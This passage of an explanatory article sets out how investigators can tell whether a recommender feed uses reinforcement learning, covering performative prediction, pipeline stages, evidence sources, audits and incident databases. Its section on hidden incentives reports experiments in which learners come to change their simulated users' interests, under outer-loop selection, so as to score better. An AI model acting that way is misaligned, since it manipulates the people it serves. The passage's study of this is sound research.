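One of their examples, recast here for a video app, shows the difference. The app predicts whether people will click on a football clip, and a higher score moves the clip up the page. If the app gave everyone the same score, fans would click 70 per cent of the time and everyone else 30 per cent. Each percentage point added to the prediction for fans raises their real click rate by 0.2 points, and each point taken off the prediction for everyone else lowers theirs by the same amount.

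| Model | Predicted clicks, fans | Actual clicks, fans | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| After one retraining | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| After two | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining settles at 75 per cent, where the prediction matches the behaviour it helps to produce. The optimal model overestimates how much fans like football. Its predictions are wrong by almost 7 points, but its total error is lower because it pushes fans towards always clicking and others towards never clicking, which makes both groups easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this model because each round takes the latest data as given and only fits the model to it.

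Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and

ε × L/c < 1.

Here ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model, L limits how fast the slope of the error measure can change, and c is the measure's minimum curvature. The condition means that a small change to the model must cause an even smaller correction at the next retraining. In the football example, each correction is one fifth of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of their conditions is not met.

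*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an example from the earlier paper that can be restated in terms of traffic. If an app puts the chance of a jam above one half, drivers avoid the road and no jam forms. Otherwise they all take it and a jam forms. A model that retrains only on the latest day's data therefore alternates indefinitely between predicting a jam with probability 0 and probability 1.

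Sudden jumps like this also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite data on Wisconsin schools, where students qualify for extra help if their predicted score is below a cutoff. The chance of graduating changes abruptly at that cutoff.

A learner can still provably reach a form of stability, however people react, if two conditions hold. Over time, its average error must be nearly as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and the operator must deploy a version chosen at random from all those the learner has produced. Keeping old data can also dampen the feedback loop. In the traffic example, a model that starts at 0 and averages all past days predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half.

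These results give limited reassurance about a real feed. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) notes that earlier proofs about retraining did not cover error measures that are non-convex in the model's parameters, as those of neural networks usually are. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, but a feed's users keep habits they formed under earlier models. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on past models. Even so, stability is a modest goal, because a feed could be stable after narrowing everyone's interests.

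### Hidden incentives and outer loops

The football example contains an incentive to change people that ordinary retraining does not respond to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a change in the training procedure could reveal such an incentive. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. It calls the incentive to cause this shift *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited training.

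One of their tests is a prediction task with two random targets that average zero, so the best immediate prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore make its next task easier by accepting slightly more than 0.25 of extra squared error now.

Another test adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that an agent plays against its own previous move.

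| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, whatever the previous move was. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE at γ = 0, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that training had revealed the agent's incentive to influence its own future situation.

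They then added an *outer loop*, a second procedure that selects among learners. In *population-based training*, many learners run in parallel. After a set number of steps, the procedure replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. They measured success only by the reward or error at the last step before each selection.

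The learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test without the outer loop, but often did with it, especially in large populations with frequent selection. The individual learners were still myopic. Those that happened to cooperate were more likely to enter the next step in a favourable situation, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning, which bootstraps, with γ = 0 and 10 per cent random exploration. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so many of its records of each move came after an earlier use of the same move. This made cooperation look better than it was at any single step. The result depended on a specially chosen starting state and one invented memory, without which the learner always defected.

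The experiment closest to a feed used a simulated news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article to a user type raised that type's interest in the article's topic. User types that liked what they saw visited more often, and the others visited less. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, with or without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every 10 steps. The researchers repeated this 20 times.

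With selection, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced more change in users among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and less among learners below that level.

The simulation is good evidence that selection can create a pressure that isn't in the training objective, but weak evidence of how strong that pressure is on a real platform. It forced users to change even without selection, and the pattern held only when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Population-based training is also an unusually powerful outer loop because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings.

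A remedy called *context swapping* rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the learner that replaces it. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests, but in the news simulation it made no noticeable difference to how much users changed under selection.

### A ranker retrained every day

A ranker that retrains each night on the previous day's clicks resembles the learners without an outer loop. It will change its users and then learn from their changed behaviour, but training doesn't reward it for causing the change. The retraining schedule alone is therefore not evidence that the ranker learned to shape its users.

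The inference becomes more plausible if the company runs several versions of the ranker, leaves each with the same users long enough to affect them, and repeatedly keeps the version that performs best on those users. Engineers' A/B tests can work as this kind of outer loop, and software is taking over some of the work. *AutoLR* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and try changes to a recommender, while people still control live tests and launches. It reports 1,586 completed evaluations but only nine launch reviews with results from live users. That is far less selection on live users than in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, where the effect was strongest with large populations and frequent selection.

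If a company randomises impressions across versions, all the versions share the same users, so none gains an advantage by changing those users, much as in context swapping. If it randomises users and waits for months, as Google's search-ads group did, a version can benefit from how it has changed the users in its own group. The experiments that best reveal long-term effects on users therefore also let a company select for those effects, even unintentionally.

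## Classifying a pipeline by component and as a whole

A request to a large feed usually passes through several models. The system cuts its catalogue to a short list, predicts how the user would respond to each item, combines those predictions into one score per item, and adjusts the order before the page appears. The three tests can give different results for different parts, so an investigator has to decide which part a label describes, or whether it describes the whole pipeline.

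### Four stages

Candidate generation comes first because accurate models are too slow to score a whole catalogue. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) names YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest among the platforms that work this way. Many candidate generators are supervised. A *two-tower* model, for example, represents the user and each item as lists of numbers, then scores an item by multiplying its list with the user's entry by entry and adding up the results. Engineers can compute the item lists in advance, which keeps the search fast. Some generators are only association rules, such as "people who bought this also bought that". YouTube's REINFORCE learner is full reinforcement learning, and the generator in Kuaishou's OneMall probably uses reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon. A platform can run several kinds of generator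 at once and pool their candidates.

The prediction stage mostly uses supervised learning. A slower model takes the features of the user and item together and estimates the chance of a click, like or share, as ByteDance's Monolith does.

The fusion layer then combines the predictions into a single score. Platforms have used hand-set formulas, supervised regression and full reinforcement learning for this step, sometimes one after another on the same platform.

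Re-ranking arranges the page as a whole, for instance by separating videos from the same creator. Engineers often write rules for this, but contextual bandits can also do it, as with the LinUCB bandit that orders rows of suggestions on a shop's product page. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) uses "re-ranking" more broadly, for the entire stage after candidate generation.

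### What a fusion layer does

Suppose a video app predicts k kinds of response to each video, o₁ to o_k. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, give the formula that a short-video platform run by the Chinese company Tencent uses to combine them:

score = α₁ log(o₁ + b₁) + α₂ log(o₂ + b₂) + … + α_k log(o_k + b_k).

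The α's are the fusion weights, and the b's are small constants that keep the logarithms well behaved.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two videos even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the app predicts that a viewer will watch 80 per cent of video P and 50 per cent of video Q, with a 2 per cent chance of liking P and an 8 per cent chance of liking Q. Suppose also that the b's are zero and the weight on viewing is 1.

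| Weight on likes | Score of P | Score of Q | Video on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.01 | −1.20 | P |
| 0.5 | −2.18 | −1.96 | Q |

Q overtakes P at a weight of about 0.34, and an investigator who examined only the prediction models could not explain why.

The simplest way to choose the weights is to set them by hand and test the result. *Bayesian optimisation* automates the search. It estimates how the outcome depends on the weights, tries a setting that looks promising or whose outcome is uncertain, updates the estimate and repeats. It resembles a bandit without context, because it picks one setting for everybody. Between searches, the live ranker follows a fixed formula.

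An *evolutionary strategy* can personalise the weights. A small network maps the user's state to weights, and the strategy searches for network parameters that give good immediate results. Zhang and colleagues point out that both methods are still myopic.

### Reinforcement learning for fusion at Tencent

Tencent's alternative, BatchRL-MTF, treats the choice of weights as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the user's profile and their responses to the last 500 videos they watched. The action is a set of 12 fusion weights, which combine the predictions of a separate supervised model. The reward is a weighted sum of the user's responses, including play time, the fraction of the video played, likes, shares and comments.

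The learner bootstraps, with a discount factor of 0.95. Its training target is

r + γ max min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are two networks' estimates of the return, and the maximum runs over possible weights for the next recommendation. Taking the lower estimate guards against optimism.

The networks may also overestimate the return from weights that never appear in the records, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues tried one standard algorithm whose estimates grew exponentially early in training, and they did not run it on live users. In BatchRL-MTF, one network proposes weights similar to those in the records, another shifts each weight slightly, and the policy picks the proposal with the highest estimated return.

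"Batch" here means offline, but the system also gathers new data from its own trials. It gives one group of users random weights and another group the current policy's weights plus noise. Engineers retrain the policy every day on the past three days of records. The fusion layer is full reinforcement learning because it credits actions for later rewards, explores, and learns repeatedly from the results.

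In a month of live tests, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods with Bayesian optimisation. A positive interaction is a response such as a like or a share.

| How the platform set the weights | Time in the app | Share of plays with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary strategy | +0.376% | +0.402% |
| BatchRL-MTF | +2.216% | +9.118% |
| BatchRL-MTF, with more reward for interactions | +2.550% | +9.651% |
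| BatchRL-MTF, with data from random weights only | +0.862% | −1.282% |
| Another batch method, CQL+SAC | +2.322% | +10.258% |

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues credit the system with gains of 2.550 and 9.651 per cent, but these came from the variant with the altered reward. CQL+SAC beat the basic version of the system on both measures, but Zhang and colleagues preferred their own method because its output was more stable.

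These are large gains for a mature platform, but they don't show how much came from looking ahead, because no live test ran the same learner with γ = 0. The evolutionary strategy was myopic, but it also used a different algorithm, so its weaker result could have other causes.

The horizon is also shorter than "long-term user satisfaction" suggests. Each trajectory covers one session, and the dataset holds 11.155 million interactions from 3.142 million sessions, or about 3.6 per session. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps, so the end of the session usually cuts off the return well before discounting does. Longer-term goals enter through the reward, a proxy in which Tencent's staff weighted each response by its statistical relationship with the time people later spent in the app.

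The policy is also limited to reordering candidates through the 12 weights. If all the weights are positive, it can never rank a video above one that has higher predictions on every measure.

The Chinese shopping site Taobao added reinforcement learning at the same point, but differently. Rawat describes a system for new products in which the state is the product's history of views and sales, and each step lasts a day. The learner scores the product's future value, and the ranker combines that score with an ordinary click prediction. The discount factor is 0.5, which corresponds to a horizon of about two days. In a one-week test, new products received 8.67 per cent more page views than when ranked by click rate alone.

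### Why the parts don't add up

The behaviour of a pipeline doesn't follow from a list of its components. Hron and colleagues make this precise with *regret*, the reward lost by not choosing the best item:

total regret = (best item in the catalogue − best item on the short list) + (best item on the short list − item shown).

The generator causes the loss in the first bracket and the ranker the loss in the second.

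Suppose videos X, Y and Z would bring 10, 8 and 3 minutes of viewing, but the ranker predicts 4, 7 and 6. The generator can send the ranker two videos.

| Short list | Video shown | Minutes watched | Lost by the generator | Lost by the ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | Y | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| X and Z | Z | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Replacing Y with X, the best video in the catalogue, improves the generator when it is judged alone, but makes the pipeline's result much worse because the ranker underrates X and shows Z instead.

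A good ranker can also do well with generators that have learned nothing. In one of Hron and colleagues' simulations, based on Amazon product data, about one item in ten earned the top reward. If ten generators each picked one item at random from separate parts of the catalogue, the ranker would have at least one such item to choose from about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Training also links the stages. Users respond only to what the ranker shows, so a generator gets no feedback on the candidates the ranker leaves out. The feedback it does get shapes its next short list, which limits what the ranker can show and learn from. Hron and colleagues prove that two common ways of training generators independently can lead to recommendations no better than random ones.

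*Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* describes one remedy, a method Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020 that trains the generator according to how the ranker responds to its candidates. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) gives one reason to do this, that the ranker has usually changed since the platform recorded the training data. A generator that did well with the earlier ranker may do badly with the current one.

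These links affect classification because a long horizon at one stage may never affect what the user sees. A generator trained on returns might nominate a documentary that brings people back next week, but a ranker that scores only tonight's minutes can put it last every time. Similarly, a fusion layer with a long horizon can't promote an item that a myopic generator left out. *CASP* (2026) notes the same problem in evaluation, where a generator can exclude the items that would have made a policy valuable.

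YouTube's tests suggest that a later stage can reduce the effect of changes to an earlier one. Rawat reports that the off-policy weight made the REINFORCE learner nominate nearly three times as many videos from outside the historically top ranks, but the weight had little effect on how much people watched. The separate ranker may have filtered out many of the new nominations, or users may have liked them about as much as the old ones.

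### Labelling the component or the whole

An investigator who labels by component finds the part that made the contested choice and names its method. The main argument for this approach is that the delayed-credit test needs a training objective, and objectives belong to components. A component label also suggests a remedy. If Tencent's platform ranked too many sensational videos first, its engineers could change the fusion policy's reward, whereas improving click predictions might make no difference.

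Accurate labels for each component can still miss what the company as a whole is doing. For example, every model in a feed may be a supervised ranker while engineers act as an outer loop, keeping whichever versions raise six-month retention. Labeling the models "supervised ranking" would leave out that selection process.

Gilbert and colleagues call this larger loop "human-driven RL". They observe that many companies combine occasionally updated prediction models with human-designed decision rules, and argue that reinforcement learning is a useful way to view the combination, whether a machine, an engineer or both make the decisions. In these terms, launching a new version is the action, the long-term metric is the reward, and the team's practice for approving launches is the policy. Gilbert and colleagues say the risks they associate with reinforcement learning arise from feedback when companies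 deploy and update systems, so these risks concern machine learning products in general.

The argument is persuasive about risk but less so as a way to classify systems. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that rearranges its shelves and keeps the layouts that raise yearly sales would be doing human-driven reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues themselves describe reinforcement learning as a metaphor for automating human judgement. They also write that having designers decide how to turn predictions into actions can reduce risks such as reward hacking, especially if someone keeps monitoring the system. For example, an engineer can refuse to launch a version that raises retention by making people anxious, which a learned policy can't do unless its designers build in that option.

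The whole-system label is therefore most useful as a description of an organisation, and it needs its own evidence, such as a named long-term metric, records of launches that depended on it, and long tests that randomised users. Without such evidence, "human-driven RL" means little more than that a company tries to improve its product.

### Three difficult cases

In the first case, only one of many generators uses reinforcement learning, as at YouTube. The label "reinforcement learning" clearly applies to that generator's nominations, but not necessarily to the ranker, which chose among all the generators' nominations and could have used any method. Applying the label to the whole recommender would extend it to choices that the learner didn't make. Describing the whole system would also require evidence about the other generators, the ranker and YouTube's launch decisions.

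A component's size is a poor guide to how much it controls the ranking. Most of the computing in Tencent's pipeline probably goes into prediction, and YouTube's Learned Ranking Function is tiny. Calling such pipelines "mostly supervised" would overlook the small learned fusion layer that sets the order. A complaint about the order therefore concerns full reinforcement learning. If the complaint is instead that the platform overestimates how much teenagers enjoy diet videos, the relevant component is the supervised predictor.

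In an end-to-end generative model, one network does the work of several stages. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with traditional ones, which score items from a fixed list of candidates. For Kuaishou's OneRec, the label for the component and the label for the recommendation software are nearly the same, and both describe reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon. Neither label covers the separate reward model, the developers who adjusted the reward, or the older system that handled most requests.

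A system called "generative" doesn't necessarily work end to end. Hou and colleagues also use the term for systems that use a generative model only to create training data or write explanations. A platform with a "generative recommender" may still have a generator, a predictor, a fusion layer and a re-ranker.

### A generator with 5 per cent of the page

Suppose a video platform has one full reinforcement-learning generator among several supervised ones. It supplies 20 per cent of the candidates but only 5 per cent of the videos shown, because the ranker tends to score the other generators' candidates higher. Parents complain that the platform shows teenagers dangerous stunts. An investigator obtains records of 100,000 videos shown to teenagers, including which generators nominated each one.

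| Who nominated the video | All videos shown | Stunt videos shown |
|---|---|---|
| The reinforcement-learning generator alone | 2,000 | 600 |
| That generator and at least one other | 3,000 | 50 |
| Other generators only | 95,000 | 350 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The reinforcement-learning generator nominated 65 per cent of the stunt videos and was the only source of 60 per cent. The platform could truthfully say that this generator nominated only 5 per cent of everything teenagers saw, or 2 per cent counting only videos that no other generator nominated, but neither figure addresses the complaint about stunt videos.

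If engineers switched this generator off, 600 stunt videos would disappear and the ranker would fill 2,000 empty places. If about 0.37 per cent of the replacements were stunts, the same share as among videos that only other generators nominated, they would add about 7, and the number of stunt videos would fall from 1,000 to about 407.

This calculation covers only the immediate effect. Clicks on the 600 videos also entered teenagers' histories and the ranker's training data, and may have led to some of the other 400. To measure the full effect, the platform would need a long test that randomised users. The group without the generator would also need a ranker trained only on its own data, because otherwise other users' clicks would still affect which videos the group saw.

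The ranker also contributed to the result by putting the stunt videos on the page. An accurate finding would be that most of the stunt videos came only from a full reinforcement-learning generator, and that a separate ranker selected them. If the investigator knew only the 20 and 5 per cent figures, the finding should be only that the platform uses a reinforcement-learning generator and that the generator's part in the stunt videos is unknown.

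### Which label to report

When a claim is about a particular choice, such as why a video appeared or ranked first, an investigator should report the component label and name the stage. If two stages contributed, as in the stunt example, the report should name both.

When a claim concerns a change that continued for months across several model versions, the investigator should also describe the whole loop, including what the models optimise, how often they retrain and which metric decides launches. "Supervised ranking, with launches chosen by six-month retention" is clearer than "human-driven RL" and can be checked.

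If a headline or database entry has room for only one label, the label should describe the stage that sets the final order, because that stage most directly controls what people see. Tencent's platform would be labeled "full reinforcement learning over supervised predictions". The label for the YouTube system with the REINFORCE generator should be "ranking method not established; one generator uses full reinforcement learning".

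## Finding the evidence and recording a verdict

To apply the three tests, an investigator needs to know how a company trained its system, but companies seldom publish that in full. Outsiders usually work from six kinds of source, which the table ranks by how much they tend to reveal about the learning method.

| Source | Control | Delayed credit | Data and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code and configuration | Often, from each model's inputs and outputs | Only with the training code | Exploration often, retraining seldom |
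| Operator's technical paper | Often | Usually | Usually |
| Sworn testimony and court exhibits | Sometimes, from internal experiments | Sometimes | Sometimes, including which metric decides launches |
| Regulatory disclosures | Inputs, but seldom effects | Seldom | Seldom |
| Patents | Only what the company considered | Only what the company considered | Only what the company considered |
| Press accounts | Effect at most | Only by quoting a better source | Only by quoting a better source |

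This order holds only if the sources concern the same component, the same date and the same *surface* (the part of the product where the disputed choice appeared, such as a home page or search results). Testimony about the disputed feed is better evidence than a technical paper about the same company's shopping page.

### How each source can mislead

Released code is the closest an outsider can get to the software that made the choice. It can show which predictions a ranker combines, whether the system searches over future steps and whether it inserts random items. But a company may release only the code that answers requests and withhold the trained weights and training code. A reader needs the weights to reproduce a ranking, and needs the training code to tell whether a network with an output named "value" learned to predict the minutes a user spends tonight or a discounted return. A good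 technical paper is therefore often better evidence for the delayed-credit test. Configuration files matter too, because a repository can contain a reinforcement learning module that the live settings switch off.

Operators' papers usually give the training target, the data and the retraining schedule. The main risk is that the paper describes something other than the system in dispute. Matveev and colleagues tested their music recommender only on recorded data, and even a live A/B test doesn't show that a company launched what it tested. The Monolith paper names BytePlus Recommend, not TikTok, and OneRec handled only a minority of Kuaishou's requests. Papers also go out of date, as when YouTube replaced its hand-designed fusion formula with the Learned Ranking Function. Papers on new methods are more likely to be accepted at conferences, so an ordinary click ranker may run for years without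 a paper, which probably makes reinforcement learning look more common than it is.

Witnesses under oath answer questions about a particular product and period, and can face penalties for lying. Court exhibits may include records of internal experiments and launch decisions, which are sometimes the only evidence that managers chose between versions of a feed based on long-term retention. But an executive may know the company's goals without knowing the system's training objective, and a slide may describe a proposal that engineers never built. The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations, so investigators should not treat it as testimony.

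Regulatory disclosures tend to describe inputs. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These are the criteria that matter most in choosing what people see, such as viewing history, not a network's learned weights. A platform can list them without revealing its training target.

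A company can patent a method without using it. Patent lawyers also write broadly, so one document may list a neural network, a decision tree and reinforcement learning as alternatives for the same step. Patents are more useful for finding engineers' names and technical terms to search for than for classifying a live system.

Press accounts vary most in reliability. If a reporter publishes an internal memo, the memo is a strong source, and the investigator should grade it rather than the article. Multiple articles that repeat the same anonymous engineer's claim count as one source.

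### Why test accounts rarely settle the matter

In a *behavioural audit*, researchers or reporters create accounts, give them ages and habits, and record what the system shows them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists audits of YouTube in its monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Promotes Banned Andrew Tate Content to Teen Users* (2023) describes a new account for a 13-year-old that received nearly 30 videos of Andrew Tate within two hours, although YouTube had banned him for misogynistic content. The OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens* (2026) describes simulated teenage accounts that received videos about extreme calorie restriction.

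Such audits can be good evidence of exposure, which may be all a complaint about harm requires. They are weak evidence of the learning method, because nearly every modern feed adapts to what an account has just watched.

Even a frozen supervised ranker can change its recommendations within a session if its input includes recent watch history. Suppose it gives every cooking video a click probability of 0.20 and every stunt video 0.10 + 0.04n, where n is the number of stunt videos among the last ten the account watched. A new account sees cooking videos first. If the auditor makes the account watch three stunt videos, the score for stunt videos rises to 0.22 and they move to the top. After ten, their score is 0.50. This can look like learning within minutes, although only the model's input has changed.

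Visible adaptation within a session is weak evidence that a feed uses full reinforcement learning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 feeds use full reinforcement learning, so the prior probability is 10 per cent, and that 95 per cent of those feeds adapt visibly within a session, as do 90 per cent of the others. Then 95 feeds with full reinforcement learning adapt, along with 810 without it. An investigator who sees a feed adapt should therefore raise the probability from 10 per cent to only 95/(95 + 810), or 10.5 per cent.

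Suppose the investigator finds an operator's paper that describes full reinforcement learning for the surface and date in question. If 30 per cent of feeds that use full reinforcement learning have such a paper, and 1 per cent of other feeds have one describing a system that never launched, the probability that this feed uses full reinforcement learning rises from 10 per cent to 30/(30 + 9), or 77 per cent.

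| What the investigator finds | How likely under full reinforcement learning | How likely otherwise | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed adapts within a session | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| A paper on the right surface and date | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| A paper on another surface or from another year | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| No paper on the right surface and date | 70% | 99% | 7.3% |

The 77 per cent figure depends heavily on how often such papers mislead. If 5 per cent of the other feeds had one, the probability would be only 40 per cent. An investigator should therefore check whether and where the system launched before looking for more papers.

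After the first few, more test accounts add almost no evidence, because they all test the same feed for the same property. An investigator who treated ten adapting accounts as independent evidence would raise the probability only from 10 to 16 per cent, and even that would be too high.

A more sophisticated audit can still produce results with more than one explanation. If two identical accounts receive different videos, the system may be exploring, or the company may have put the accounts in different A/B test groups. If a feed shows a tired viewer something less absorbing, the system may be planning ahead or following a hand-written diversity rule. Scripted accounts also don't get tired, and the auditor can't see what reward the system expected. Audits are more useful for identifying rule-based systems. If posts appear in exact reverse order of time on every account, or a shop's price always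 stays one per cent below its cheapest rival's, a fixed rule is by far the simplest explanation.

### What incident databases record

Many investigators will first come across a system in an incident database. These databases help investigators find cases and the reports behind them, but they rarely establish how a system learned.

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026. The database's editors rely mainly on press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that technical facts are often unavailable, and that even an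 operator may have lost them or never recorded them.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 263* is typical of the problem. It concerns a young man's alleged radicalisation by YouTube's recommendations and dates the incident to September 2015, but its only report is a New York Times article from 2019. A paper about YouTube's ranker would need to cover the period when he was watching, not the year the article appeared. Paeth and colleagues note that a long incident may involve several versions of a system, each with its own methods and failures.

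The AI Incident Database's *Incident 281* shows why the component also matters. According to its title, YouTube's algorithms failed to remove videos about suicide and self-harm, and its description adds that young users allegedly saw them through recommendations. Removing videos and recommending them are separate tasks, so evidence about the model used for one is not enough to classify the model used for the other.

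#### Known and potential technology

Of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the most relevant to classification because it has a field for technology. The taxonomy's guide, *GMF*, defines a "known" technology as one that is "almost certainly" part of the system and a "potential" technology as one that probably is. Annotators attach passages from the incident reports to their labels and can explain their reasoning in comments.

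*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, starts with the system's goal, which reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge of how engineers build such systems, to choose likely technologies. The paper's example is the arrest of a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A news report explained that Facebook had moved to neural machine translation, which directly supports a neural-network label. Reports about feeds are seldom that specific.

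About the first 41 incidents, 48.68 per cent of the labels were known and 51.32 per cent were potential. By 2024, annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. The guide gives these counts for the five technologies it displays in each field.

| Known technology | Incidents | Potential technology | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual object detection | 74 | Convolutional neural network | 39 |
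| Image segmentation | 50 | Transformer | 33 |
| Convolutional neural network | 47 | Regression | 24 |
| Face detection | 36 | Visual object detection | 22 |
| Distributional learning | 26 | Conditional logic | 20 |

Reinforcement learning appears in neither list. If the lists show only the most common labels, as their descending order suggests, at most 26 incidents are labelled with it as a known technology and at most 20 as a potential one. An exact count requires searching the database. A low count wouldn't show that reinforcement learning is safe or rare, because few of the labelled incidents involve feeds. Autonomous driving is labelled as the system's known goal in 37 incidents, compared with 16 for content recommendation and 15 for automated content curation.

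The distinction between known and potential technology is a good model for any investigator, but labels inferred from similar incidents are not independent. If an annotator labels reinforcement learning as a potential technology in one video feed because of a remark in a conference talk, other annotators may treat that incident as a precedent, and ten labels could end up resting on one remark. The supporting passage is therefore more valuable than the label. Another taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has open-ended tags for tools and techniques, and the most common tag, on 19 incidents, is simply "machine learning".

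#### Labels written by language models

The OECD's monitor is more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the daily process starts with Event Registry, which groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models classify each AI-related event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (possible harm) or neither, and then check the individual articles. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, and helps to merge duplicates. The methodology gives two different figures for the output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day and 30 on average. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

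The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. That suits breaking news, but technical evidence often appears later, in a court exhibit or a conference paper. The OECD warns that the process is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. The OECD's label "AI system" is also too broad to identify a learning method. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations, so it applies equally to supervised rankers, bandits and full reinforcement learning.

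The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the AI Incident Database's reports, and covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The Initiative lists categories for the type of risk, its cause, the severity of harm and the risk level under EU law, but none for the learning method. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot-checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents.

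It is easy to read too much into its causal labels. For Incident 263, the labels are "AI" for cause, "post-deployment" for timing and "unintentional" for intent. The intent label records whether a report presents the outcome as expected, so it doesn't show whether the training objective rewarded that outcome.

### Wording traps

The word "reinforcement" can mislead. In psychology, *reinforcement* means following a behaviour with something that makes it more likely to happen again. *Intermittent reinforcement* does so only some of the time, as a slot machine does. When a lawsuit or article accuses an app of "intermittent reinforcement", the learner is the user, rather than the software as in reinforcement learning.

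A messaging app that does no learning can still reinforce its users intermittently. Suppose someone opens it ten times a day and finds a new message on three unpredictable occasions. The messages may train that person to keep checking, although the app only displays them in order of arrival. Conversely, a full reinforcement-learning system could reward its users on a regular schedule. An investigator should ask who receives the reward, because a reward for the user is not evidence of a reward in the training objective. Writers also use "reinforce" to mean simply "strengthen", as in "the feed reinforces stereotypes".

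The phrase "addictive algorithm" can also mislead, because it describes an effect on people rather than how a system learns. The OECD's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit Over AI-Driven Social Media Harm to Minors* (2026) uses the phrase "addictive algorithms" and counts autoplay and infinite scroll as AI systems. Both features can work by fixed rules, such as starting another video when one ends. A learned model may choose that video, but autoplay doesn't show how the model learned. A settlement doesn't show this either, because it ends a case without a trial verdict.

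| Wording | Tempting reading | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| "It learns what you like" | Training continues as you watch | A frozen model reads your recent history |
| "A feedback loop" | Full reinforcement learning | A supervised ranker retrains on clicks it influenced |
| "Optimised for long-term value" | Training credits later rewards | A company goal, a launch metric or a late label |
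| "Rewards" | Numbers in a training objective | Loyalty points or payments to video makers |
| "Policy" | A learned rule for choosing actions | The company's rules about permitted content |
| "Explore" | Deliberate trials of uncertain actions | The name of a page in the app |

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models, causes a newer kind of confusion. A platform might use a language model trained this way to tag videos by topic, then pass the tags to a supervised ranker. The statement "our feed uses a model trained with reinforcement learning" would be true, but that model learned to produce text that people prefer, and the supervised ranker orders the videos.

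### A verdict form

The one-page form below covers one component, so an investigator who suspects two should fill it in twice. The example concerns an invented video app whose engineers published a paper in July 2024, eight months before the incident.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The page or feature where the choice appeared | Home feed of the mobile app |
| Date | When the choice was made, not when the press reported it | March 2025 |
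| Component | The stage that made the choice | Fusion layer, which set the final order |
| Control | Effect, representation and optimisation, answered separately | Effect: yes, assumed for a large feed. Representation: unknown. Optimisation: no |
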